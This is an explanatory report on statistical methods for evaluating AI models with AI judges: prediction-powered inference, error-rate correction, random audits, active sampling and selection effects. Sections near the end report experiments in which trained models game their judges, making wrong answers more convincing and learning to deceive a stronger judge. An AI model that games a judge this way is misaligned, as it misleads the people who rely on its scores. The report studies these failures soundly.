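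An average can be reliable even when many of the individual verdicts behind it are not. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, an October 2026 paper, studied panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks, where the majority verdict was wrong 19 to 37 percent of the time. They estimate the risk of each verdict without using any labels, from three warning signs:

- The panel's combined probability is close to 50 percent.
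- A judge's confidence is low, or clashes with what the other judges' answers would predict.
- The probabilities change when the researchers swap the answers or alter the judging criteria.

Each sign becomes a number from 0 to 1 that shows how it ranks among other questions. If these numbers are *u*, *c* and *s*, the risk score is

1 − [(1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)]^(1/3).

Values of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 give a score of 0.79. In one case, a panel unanimously chose the answer that people had rejected. Counting votes would have suggested no risk, but the score was 0.97 because swapping the answers had an unusually large effect.

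On average, 14.7 percent of the verdicts in the half with the lowest risk scores were wrong, compared with about 27 percent of all verdicts. A simpler method, which ranks verdicts only by how close the panel's average probability was to 50 percent, achieves most of this improvement. The half farthest from 50 percent had an error rate of 17.4 percent.

The foundation should not drop the doubtful verdicts from a candidate's score. They may come from the hardest questions, so dropping them could inflate the score of a candidate that does badly on those. About one in seven of the apparently safe verdicts was still wrong, so a low risk score can't replace a trusted label.

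### Errors that more questions cannot remove

Suppose the evaluator marks each answer as good or bad. It accepts 90 percent of the good answers and rejects 80 percent of the bad ones. If a share *t* of a candidate's answers are good, the share that the evaluator accepts is

0.9*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*) = 0.2 + 0.7*t*.

A candidate with 60 percent good answers scores 62 percent, and one with 70 percent scores 69 percent. The scores rank the two candidates correctly but shrink the gap between them from 10 points to 7.

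The ranking can change if the evaluator's error rates differ between candidates. Suppose a third candidate writes so fluently that the evaluator still accepts 90 percent of its good answers but rejects only 65 percent of its bad ones. If 55 percent of its answers are good, it scores 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.45, or about 65 percent, and beats the candidate with 60 percent good answers, which scores 62. As with a biased proxy score, adding questions makes the wrong winner look more certain. The lead of about 3 points is half a standard error with 100 questions and almost five with 10,000.

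Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that such differences matter more than a judge's overall accuracy. They ranked ten leading models of 2024 on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, using a judge's answers instead of the correct ones. Llama 3 70B answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, but the ranking was badly wrong when it was the judge. A simulated judge that was right only 60 percent of the time, but made random mistakes, ranked the models almost perfectly.

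An evaluator that usually agrees with experts can still rank candidates in the wrong order. If it agrees with them on 95 percent of each candidate's answers, its errors could raise the weaker candidate's score by 5 points and lower the stronger one's by 5. That would reverse their order if they were less than 10 points apart.

The foundation can't find such errors by analysing the verdicts alone. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves this for a standard model of pairwise judging in which both quality and features such as length affect the verdict. If longer answers win more often, they may be better or the judge may simply favour length, and the comparisons can't show which. A statistical method that appears to separate the two relies on an assumption made in advance. Trusted labels can test that assumption, and so can comparisons designed for the purpose, such as between versions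 of one answer that differ only in formatting.

### Correcting a score with trusted labels

Suppose experts label a random 100 of one candidate's 300 answers, and the evaluator judges all 300:

| | Experts say good | Experts say bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Evaluator rejects | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 200 answers without labels, the evaluator accepts 130, or 65 percent.

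*Error-rate correction* works backwards from the evaluator's error rates. In the labelled sample, the evaluator accepted 54 of the 60 good answers, a share *s* of 0.9, and 8 of the 40 bad ones, a share *f* of 0.2. Because the share it accepts is *f* + (*s* − *f*)*t*, the true share of good answers is

*t* = (share accepted − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For the unlabelled answers, this gives (0.65 − 0.2)/0.7, or 64.3 percent. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator, *s* − *f*, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers at the same rate.

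*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the evaluator's average without using its error rates. The method adds the average of label minus verdict in the labelled sample to the evaluator's average on the unlabelled answers. The evaluator accepted 65 percent of the unlabelled answers. In the labelled sample, the experts accepted 60 percent and the evaluator 62, a difference of −2 points, so the corrected estimate is 63 percent. The correction removes the evaluator's bias on average, whatever its cause, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample.

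A refined version, called PPI++, gives the evaluator less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

average label + *w* × (average verdict on unlabelled answers − average verdict on labelled answers).

With a weight *w* of 1, this is the original method. With a weight of 0, the evaluator's verdicts don't affect the estimate. The best weight is the covariance between labels and verdicts, divided by the product of (1 + labelled/unlabelled answers) and the variance of the verdicts. Here it is 0.168/(1.5 × 0.236), or about 0.48, so the estimate is 60 + 0.48 × (65 − 62), or 61.4 percent.

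The methods differ in how much chance affects them. If the true share of good answers is 60 percent, the standard errors are as follows:

| Method | Estimate (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 60.0 | 4.9 |
| Error-rate correction | 64.3 | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 63.0 | 5.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 61.4 | 4.0 |

In this example, error-rate correction is worse than ignoring the evaluator. It increases random variation, as the correction for wrongly recorded outcomes does, and adds the uncertainty in both error rates. With the best weight, the 200 extra verdicts are worth about 50 extra expert labels.

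*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024) applied prediction-powered inference to model evaluation and found that using GPT-4's verdicts could increase the effective size of a human-labeled sample by up to 50 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared error-rate correction with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, and found that PPI++ needed less data for yes/no verdicts.

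Prediction-powered inference also works for ratings and forecasts. Suppose 100 of the foundation's 400 open questions have resolved. On these, the candidate's average Brier score is 0.20 and its average proxy score is 0.03, a difference of 0.17. If its average proxy score on the other 300 is 0.04, adding this difference gives an estimated Brier score of 0.21 on those questions. But the first questions to resolve are usually short-term ones. The foundation would have to assume that the difference is the same for longer-term questions, or wait until a random sample has resolved.

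Expert labels contain errors too. Yang, Hou and Yang compared judges with people on 200 answers to technical questions. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.62 for the best judge and 0.56 for people. On such questions, some of the evaluator's apparent errors may be the experts' mistakes, and the correction would carry those mistakes into the score. Having two experts label some of the same answers would show how serious this problem is.

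### Sharing one correction between candidates

If the evaluator makes the same errors for every candidate, error-rate correction lets the foundation measure those errors once and never pay for labels again. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs labelled answers from each candidate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut in May 2026. The candidates were two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and both judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were larger. The judges read a candidate's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, without its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives its estimated lead, with a negative number if Qwen appeared better:

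| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error-rate correction, Qwen's labels used for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Error-rate correction, each model's own labels | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts picked the wrong winner, and the shared correction made the mistake much larger. The reason is that *f* cancels when both candidates have the same error rates, which leaves

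estimated lead = difference in raw scores / *J*.

Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen, and −12.7/0.38 is about −33. When *J* is positive, a shared correction can therefore only magnify the raw gap, not reverse it. In the foundation's example, the correction would increase the fluent candidate's undeserved lead from about 3 points to almost 5.

Mistral Large accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6 percent of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 showed nearly the same difference, even though it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3. For Gemma 3, Mistral Large had a *J* of only 0.09, so it barely distinguished correct reasoning from incorrect. The correction with each model's own labels was therefore useless, with a 95 percent range from −64 to +53 points.

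PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated its lead. The overestimate may be partly due to chance, because all the estimates used labels from the same random third of the questions.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each candidate before sharing a correction. A large difference in *J* is a clear warning, but the lack of one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction with Mistral Large still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with a 95 percent range of 3 to 16 points. PPI++ put Qwen 0.9 points ahead, with a range that included zero.

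Checking *J* requires labelled answers from every candidate, which removes much of the saving. The foundation should therefore budget for labelling each candidate's answers and use PPI++. If it later evaluates many similar models and *J* has stayed the same across several of them, it could share a correction between models.

### When labels are scarce

With only 20 or 30 labels, the estimated error rates can be far off. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, proposed a remedy in April 2026, which is to limit how far the estimates can stray:

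1. Use the labelled sample to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. The researchers use ranges with a 75 percent chance of containing the true rate. In the foundation's example, the evaluator would accept about 84 to 93 percent of good answers and 14 to 29 percent of bad ones.
2. Search for the combination of error rates and true score that best fits all the labels and verdicts, without leaving those ranges.

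The ranges narrow automatically as labels accumulate. If a range is too narrow and misses the true rate, the estimate will be biased, and more verdicts will not fix it. Ranges that are too wide have no effect. The method accepts a small bias to reduce random variation, which is worthwhile mainly when there are few labels.

If only 5 percent of a candidate's answers are bad, an error in the estimate of how often the judge rejects good answers distorts the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the estimate of how often it catches bad ones. A foundation with a good candidate should therefore make sure that its sample measures the rate of wrongful rejections well.

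Some tests used a judge larger than the candidate, such as Llama 3.3 70B checking the much weaker Alpaca 7B for unsafe answers. The method had an average squared error up to about 9 percent lower than alternatives such as PPI++, roughly the improvement that 10 percent more labels would give. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence and estimated each group's error rates separately reduced the error by up to about 30 percent, equivalent to roughly 40 percent more labels. All the verdicts were yes/no decisions about safety or toxicity, so the gains may differ for answers about a charity's value.

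### How many labels an evaluator can save

Dorner and colleagues worked out how far any unbiased method of this kind can reduce the need for labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, each label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, even with unlimited free verdicts. The judge's mistakes still have to be measured, and only labels can do that.

They then proved that this number is at most 2 when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the candidate gives good answers. For example, if 85 percent of a candidate's answers are good, a judge that agrees with experts on 80 percent of answers can at most halve the number of labels needed.

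The limit is higher when the evaluator is stronger. If the evaluator makes ε times as many mistakes as the candidate, where ε is less than 1, and at least half of the candidate's answers are good, the limit is 2/ε. For example, if the evaluator is wrong on 10 percent of its verdicts and the candidate is wrong on 40 percent of its answers, ε is 0.25 and the limit is 8.

The actual saving can be much smaller than the limit. For a candidate with 60 percent good answers and unlimited verdicts, it would be:

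| Good answers accepted (%) | Bad answers rejected (%) | Limit (2/ε) | What each label is actually worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 3.3 | 1.3 labels |
| 90 | 80 | 5.7 | 2.0 labels |
| 97 | 95 | 21 | 6.6 labels |
| 99 | 99 | 80 | 24 labels |

The evaluator in the running example accepts 90 percent of good answers and rejects 80 percent of bad ones. It makes about a third as many mistakes as the candidate, but it can at most halve the number of labels needed. Only an evaluator that is almost always right can reduce that number much further.

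In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, yes/no verdicts more than doubled the value of labels almost exclusively when the best models of 2024 judged a far weaker one, Llama 2 7B, on MMLU. GPT-4's verdicts on Llama 3 70B did not double it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even the strongest judge's verdicts on the weakest model did not double it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped somewhat. Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities slightly more than doubled the value of labels for Llama 3 70B, which was only 5 percent less accurate than the judge.

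All of these models are old, and the gap between a current frontier model and a cheap in-house model may be wider than most gaps in the study. But unlike the study's questions, a charity's value has no answer key, so even a very strong evaluator may often disagree with the experts. The foundation can estimate its own saving by calculating ρ from its first 100 labels. If ρ is 0.9, each label is worth up to five labels without the evaluator, and the foundation can afford to evaluate several candidates. If ρ is 0.4, each label is worth at most 1.2, and paying for more verdicts would waste money.

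## Sending a sample of questions to a costlier or later judge

The foundation can also ask the candidate to predict expert verdicts, and then pay for only a few of them. Suppose it writes 1,000 subjective questions, such as whether a panel of five health economists would find that charity A created more than twice as much value as charity B. At 100 hours of expert time per question, judging all of them would take 100,000 hours. A random audit takes 5,000:

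1. The candidate gives a probability for the panel's verdict on each of the 1,000 questions, and software saves the answers.
2. The foundation draws 50 questions at random.
3. The panel studies those 50.
4. The candidate's score is its average Brier score on the 50.

Each question has a 5 percent chance of counting, so its expected penalty is 0.05 times what it would be if the panel judged every question. This doesn't change which report has the lowest expected penalty. Because the Brier score is proper, that report is still the candidate's real belief.

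This holds only if nobody knows in advance which questions will be drawn and the draw doesn't depend on the answers. A developer that knew which 50 questions would count could ignore the other 950. If the foundation checked only answers above 50 percent, a candidate whose actual estimate was 60 percent would have an expected penalty of 0.24 for answering 60 percent and none for answering 49 percent.

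Honest reporting is free, but careful research isn't, and someone has to pay for the candidate's searches and computing time. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out how often a trusted judge has to check before effort pays:

minimum chance of a check = cost of effort / gain from effort when checked.

If research costs a developer $1 per question and adds $20 to its expected reward when a question is checked, a 5 percent chance of a check is just enough to cover the cost. With 50 checks for 10,000 questions, the chance falls to 0.5 percent and the added reward would have to be $200. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) likewise points out that harsh enough penalties can motivate effort even when checks are rare.

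Gao and colleagues show that rewarding the candidate on the other 950 questions for agreeing with other models can backfire. In their example, students grade each other's essays. If everyone else grades by counting grammatical mistakes, a student who reads the essay carefully does more work and agrees with the others less, so the checks have to outweigh the reward for agreeing. Under mild conditions, combining checks with any of the peer-prediction methods they examined required at least as many checks as giving a fixed reward for unchecked work. The foundation can still use the evaluator's verdicts on the 950 to estimate the candidate's quality, but it shouldn't reward the candidate for agreeing with them.

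Results from a small sample are noisy. In the earlier example, every event had a 30 percent chance, and candidate A's forecast was 30 percent while candidate B's was 40. B would score better than A about 22 percent of the time with 50 yes/no verdicts, but almost never with 1,000. The foundation can reduce the noise by asking the panel for a probability or a ratio instead of a yes or no.

Ozzie Gooen described this design in 2018 under the name "prediction-augmented evaluation". In his example, a reviewer gives research papers thorough and trusted scores from 1 to 10, but there are far too many papers for her to review. Other people predict her scores for 100 papers, and at the end of the month she reviews 10 of them, chosen at random. Because she reviews so few, she might spend 40 hours on a paper instead of 4. After several rounds, outsiders can see whose predictions to trust on the papers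 she never reads.

### Predicting a trusted researcher

A later experiment tested this with a real judge, the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who was known for checking claims in non-fiction books. She picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on a first estimate of how likely each claim was to be true. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

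She spent six hours researching eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. During her research she could read the forecasters' sources and arguments but not their opinions and probabilities, which the organisers had removed. Afterwards she saw the full material and changed none of her conclusions.

The first group of forecasters consisted of 19 people from the organisers' own network, some of them very experienced. Their average forecast did about as well as giving a 70 percent chance to something that turns out to be true. The second group, recruited later from an online platform for paid tasks, did about as badly as giving such a thing a 5 percent chance, and so did Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates.

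Most of the first group's improvement on her estimates came from the first two predictions on each question. The organisers suggested that this was because the first person to answer was often one of the best, later forecasters could see the running average and may have anchored on it, and much of the gain may have come simply from making the estimates less confident. The second group never reliably improved on her estimates.

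The organisers put the first group's cost at 120 percent of the cost of asking Van Nostrand directly, and its benefit per unit of cost at about 73 percent of hers. This implies that the group supplied almost 90 percent as much information as her research did. The second group's benefit was negative. With human forecasters, the method was less cost-effective than asking her directly, though the organisers hadn't tried to keep its cost down. A candidate model that costs a hundredth as much as the expert would be worth using even if it supplied only a tenth of the information.

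The organisers called the project an exploration because it covered few questions and they made several decisions along the way. They added the second group only after the first had finished, and its members didn't know who the judge was. Forecasts in two smaller, earlier trials had been poor. Van Nostrand had also read the forecasters' arguments, which may have influenced her conclusions. She checked eight claims out of ten, so the experiment shows that some people can predict a careful judge, but it doesn't show that they would try as hard if she checked one in twenty.

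The organisers also warned that the easiest questions to predict may not be the important ones. A crowd that predicts "no investment" for each of 100 start-ups might match an investor's decision 99 times and miss the one company that earns all the money. A foundation whose grants vary as much in value should sample its largest grants more often than the rest.

### Models that predict their own grades

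In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether language models can predict how a judge will grade their answers. They gave eleven models, with 0.9 to 120 billion parameters, questions on medicine, general facts, competition maths, university subjects and scientific programming. Before answering, each model predicted whether the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, would grade its answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The aim was to let a small model hand off the questions it expects to answer badly.

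Without help, the smaller models typically did no better than guessing, while models that reason before answering often did better. The researchers then tried two remedies. One was a "report card" in the prompt, which listed the grade the model had received most often on each kind of question. The other was to train the model on its past questions and the grades it had actually received. The table gives the average change in the share of correct predictions:

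| Model | Report card (points) | Training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −10 | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +55 | +52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +7 | +24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | +7 |

These gains are less impressive than they look. If a small model's answers to competition maths are bad 95 percent of the time, it can be right 95 percent of the time by always predicting "bad", without being able to tell which answers are good. Following the report card amounts to roughly that. Ashley and colleagues note that training worked best for small models, whose grades were more concentrated. The foundation should therefore compare a candidate's predictions with a rule that always predicts the most common verdict, and ask the candidate for probabilities instead of one-word predictions.

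Llama 3.3 70B, the judge, also took the test, so it was predicting its own verdicts on its own answers. The report card raised its accuracy by 37 points, so being the judge had not been enough for it to predict those verdicts well. All of these models are old, and the study didn't test a random audit because the judge graded every answer.

### Checking the doubtful verdicts more often

A uniform draw spends most of the experts' time confirming verdicts that the evaluator got right. *Active sampling* draws a question more often if the evaluator is likely to be wrong about it, and then weights the result to undo the imbalance. In June 2025, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best way to do this. Each question that the foundation doesn't draw keeps its cheap verdict. Each question that it draws counts as

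cheap verdict + (thorough verdict − cheap verdict) / probability of drawing it.

A question with a 1 in 8 chance of being drawn therefore has its correction multiplied by 8, so that it also represents seven similar questions the experts never saw. On average, the estimate equals the result the experts would have reached by judging the whole set. It is most precise when each question's probability of being drawn is proportional to the square root of the evaluator's expected squared error on that question, capped at 1. For yes/no verdicts, the expected squared error is the chance that the evaluator is wrong.

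Suppose the evaluator grades a candidate's 1,000 answers and is wrong about 2 percent of the 800 easy ones and 32 percent of the 200 hard ones. The square root of 0.32 is four times the square root of 0.02, so the foundation should be four times as likely to sample each hard question as each easy one. If it can get 50 expert verdicts, each easy question should have a 1 in 32 chance of being sampled and each hard one a 1 in 8 chance, which gives about 25 of each.

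The experts confirm all 25 easy verdicts and overturn 8 of the hard ones. The evaluator had wrongly accepted six of those answers and wrongly rejected two, for a net correction of −4. Each hard question in the sample has a weight of 8, so the correction to the full set is −32 answers, which lowers the estimate from 65 to 61.8 percent. Without the weights, the foundation would have subtracted 4/50, or 8 percentage points, which is too much because hard questions make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the set.

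If 60 percent of the answers are really good, the three ways of using 50 expert verdicts compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Expert verdicts alone | 6.8 |
| Evaluator's verdicts, corrected with a uniform draw | 3.9 |
| Evaluator's verdicts, corrected with active sampling | 3.1 |

The uniform draw would need about 78 expert verdicts to match active sampling. But active sampling is risky if the evaluator is wrong on questions that seem easy. If the expert overturned one verdict on an easy question, the estimate would move by 32 answers, or 3.2 points. If the foundation had given easy questions a 1 in 500 chance of being drawn, the estimate would move by 50 points. Every question should therefore keep a reasonable minimum chance of being drawn.

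In their main test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 answered people's chatbot questions better than Claude 2.1 did. The expensive verdict on each question was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small Gemma model trained to predict that majority. To reach a typical error of 5 points, active sampling needed about 40 percent of the budget required with expensive verdicts alone. When the data included only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50 percent.

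Much of that saving came from having a cheap judge at all. Active sampling was only slightly better than uniform random sampling on the full data and on a set of factual questions with human labels, because the cheap judge's stated uncertainty varied little between questions and was often wrong. Sampling based on the judge's actual errors would often have done much better. The foundation can start with uniform sampling and switch to active sampling once it can tell from its labels which kinds of question the evaluator gets wrong.

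The researchers also give the best rate for a uniform draw:

√[(cost of a cheap verdict / cost of a thorough one) × error / (variance of thorough verdicts − error)].

Here the error is the average squared difference between the two verdicts, 0.08 in the example, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Checking 5 percent is therefore best if a thorough verdict costs 200 times as much as a cheap one. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of questions, so with only 1,000, the foundation should check as many as it can afford.

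Checking some answers more often than others need not distort the candidate's incentives either. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) studies schemes in which the chance of a check depends on the grade a student reports. The foundation can solve the earlier problem with answers above 50 percent by dividing each checked answer's penalty by its chance of being checked, which must be above zero. An answer with a 2 percent chance of being checked then carries a penalty 50 times as large, so the candidate gains nothing on average by steering towards answers that the foundation rarely checks.

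### Leaving the verdict to a future model

The costlier judge can be an AI that doesn't exist yet. Gooen has proposed that a person or an AI recommend a strategy today, and that the most trusted AI evaluator available in ten years rate it. Forecasting systems would predict the rating in the meantime. Instead of setting a date, the people involved could agree on how capable an AI must be before they would trust it to judge. In the foundation's case, a model in 2036 could read everything known by then about a charity, and it might be cheap enough to judge all 1,000 answers instead of 50.

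One objection is that the foundation has to choose a model now. The economist Robin Hanson faced the same problem with a similar proposal for science, in which historians would evaluate a random few of today's papers in about 30 years. He proposed a market where people bet on a paper's eventual rank and can sell their bets at any time, as they can with 30-year bonds. The foundation could use shorter steps. This year's evaluator would predict the verdict of next year's best model, which would judge a random 50 questions and predict the verdict of its own successor. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that their self-resolving markets, which settle on a later forecast, could also be used for questions whose outcomes will eventually be known. But each step can carry an error forward, and successive models that learn from similar data may all make the same mistake.

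The later evaluation may also never happen. The foundation could close, lose its files or lose interest. If the chance of this is 50 percent, a 5 percent audit is effectively a 2.5 percent audit, and any reward has to double to compensate. Honest answers still earn the highest expected reward as long as the chance of cancellation doesn't depend on the answers. It would depend on them if the foundation tended to cancel audits that might embarrass it, so the foundation could put the money and the sealed answers in a trust. The problem is smaller for a model that has finished training, because it answers whether or not a reward ever comes. In that case the foundation only needs to keep the records.

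A candidate can predict the verdicts of a much smarter judge on average without following the judge's reasoning. Suppose the candidate assigns a 60 percent chance to a charity having done more good than cash transfers would have. It also predicts a 61 percent chance that the future judge will answer 95 percent and a 39 percent chance that it will answer 5 percent. The candidate's best report is still about 60 percent, the average of those possible verdicts. Its score will be poor, but so will every other candidate's, and the foundation only needs to know which candidate is better.

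The reply is weaker if no candidate can foresee how the judge will reason, because no track record then supports the candidates' probabilities. The small models couldn't predict Llama's grades, and the paid forecasters couldn't predict Van Nostrand, which are both reasons to expect this problem. The foundation should give the candidates examples of past verdicts from the strongest judge it has.

The hardest objection is that a future model may have values that the foundation would reject. If it cares about insects as much as people, its verdict on a malaria charity that sprays insecticide will be of little use to the foundation. The foundation can reduce this risk by specifying the values in the question, as it did when it defined value as years of healthy life. It can also ask the judge what the foundation's own panel would conclude after long study, and accept the judge's verdicts only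 if the judge does well on questions that experts have answered and that have never been public. The foundation has to choose these tests in advance, or someone could try several future judges and keep the one with the most convenient verdicts. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the judge shares the panel's values on questions the panel never considered.

### How much the judge should find out

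A thorough judge is expensive, so it matters how thorough it has to be. Gooen argues in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* that a judge needs only roughly the information the forecasters had. If their forecasts are calibrated, further research will leave the judge's estimates about the same on average. The forecasters would therefore give the same answers whether or not the judge did the research, and the research would only make their scores more random.

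The arithmetic supports this. Suppose the documents justify a probability of 60 percent. The candidate says 60 and a rival says 70. A quick judge reads the same documents and also says 60. A thorough judge investigates further and ends up at 90 percent half of the time and 30 percent the other half. The average squared distances are:

| | Quick judge | Thorough judge |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate (60 percent) | 0 | 0.09 |
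| Rival (70 percent) | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The candidate leads by 0.01 on average with either judge. The quick judge gets the order right from the first question, but with the thorough judge the lead varies between +0.07 and −0.05 from question to question, so it takes 144 questions for the average lead to reach two standard errors.

Gooen acknowledges that the argument depends on calibration. If the documents don't mention that the charity counted some nets twice, a quick judge will favour candidates that also miss this, just as a biased proxy score favours candidates that share its bias. On a subjective question, only new information can reveal the mistake.

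It also depends on the judge seeing what the forecasters knew. Gooen expects forecasters to share the evidence that supports their forecasts, but they have less reason to share evidence against them. In the industrial revolution experiment, forecasters also earned more by beating the group's average, so a comment that helped the others could cost them money. A language model may not be able to list the training data behind its hunch. As in deliberation, a persuasive candidate could steer a judge that relies entirely on what the candidate tells it.

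The foundation can test how much research it needs by researching a random sample of its verdicts further. Van Nostrand did a version of this when she picked two of her eight claims at random and spent three more hours on each. For example, the foundation's panel could give a quick verdict on all 50 questions and study a random 25 of them at length. If the longer study raises the probabilities about as often as it lowers them, quick verdicts are good enough for comparing candidates. If it mostly moves them one way, the quick verdicts are biased. If the changes are typically 20 points, chance alone would shift the average by about 4 points, so 25 questions would reveal a bias of 8 points or more but could easily miss one of 3 points.

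## How mediocre and complex protocols fail

A protocol is *mediocre* if its verdicts beat chance but partly reward something other than good judgement, such as polish or conventional opinion. An evaluator that favours well-written answers will usually pick the better one, because careful models also tend to write clearly. One that relies on the standard view of a charity will usually be right too, but it will mark down a candidate that spots a mistake in it, as a biased proxy score would. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that AI judges often confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance.

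### When a rough score becomes a target

Suppose a protocol's score is the candidate's quality plus a bonus for polish. Suppose also that, among models from different developers, the standard deviation is 10 points for quality and 5 for the bonus, and the two are unrelated. Quality then accounts for 100/125, or 80 percent, of the variance in scores, and the protocol picks the better of two models about 85 percent of the time, which is good enough for a rough comparison.

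Now suppose a developer writes 27 sets of instructions for one model and submits the version with the highest score. The standard deviation of quality across these versions is only 1 point, while that of the bonus is still 5, so quality accounts for 1/26, or 4 percent, of the variance in scores. The winning version will score about 10 points above the average version, but its quality will be only about 0.4 points higher.

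The same thing happens in practice. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the share of programs the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When the judge chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 percent. With the larger Qwen3-8B as judge, the gap after selection was still 38 points.

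Training on a judge's verdicts can do more damage than selection. In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and then trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. The model had learned to make its mistakes more convincing, and they convinced other judges too:

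| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the trained model's own judge) | 65 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Panel of the first three, all of which must accept | 44 | 55 |

Qwen3-14B is the closest match to the foundation's evaluator because it judged a weaker model. It accepted most of the wrong answers, though fewer than the smaller Qwen judge did. A judge's pass rate can exceed the candidate's true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the maximum gap shrinks as the candidate becomes more accurate. When the candidate could reason and got 84 percent of its answers right, the gap was only 9 points.

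In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general requests that, unlike those maths problems, have no right answers. They taught small judges to imitate a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained other models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually earned top scores from the small judges while their scores from the stronger judge fell. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a checklist for each request raised its agreement with the stronger judge from 42 to 61 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but models trained with a checklist-guided judge still learned to exploit it. When the small judges reasoned first, the stronger judge rated the trained models highly, but those models had learned to write responses that deceived the stronger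 judge.

A strong evaluator resists some of the cruder tricks. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a judge with 3 billion parameters began to write overly long, repetitive and excessively polite replies. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5.

In Zhou's maths experiment, a judge told to recompute each problem and reject doubtful answers still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong ones. It accepted only 1.2 percent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. Writing a solution first backfired for the weakest judge on the coding problems, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

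The step also needs a question with one right answer. The evaluator could write its own estimate of a charity's value before reading the candidate's, but the verdict would be close to a proxy score and would share its bias. For subjective questions, the foundation should keep the evaluator's verdicts away from anyone training or tuning a candidate, and should keep some anchor questions secret. If a new version of the candidate scores higher with the evaluator but no better on the secret anchors, the improvement may not be real.

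### The winner's luck

Selection distorts scores even when the evaluator has no bias. Suppose the foundation tests ten equally good candidates and each score has a standard error of 0.05, about what 100 yes/no verdicts give. One candidate will come first by luck. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, so the winner will look 1.54 × 0.05, or about 0.08, better than it is. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates:

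| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 27 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.13 |

If all the candidates answer the same questions, their errors will be correlated and the overstatement will be smaller. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement would be about 0.05.

The winner is usually still the best choice. If the candidates' true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner of ten will appear to be about 0.11 above the average candidate but will really be about 0.05 above it. The foundation should therefore pick the winner but expect its true score to be lower than its measured score.

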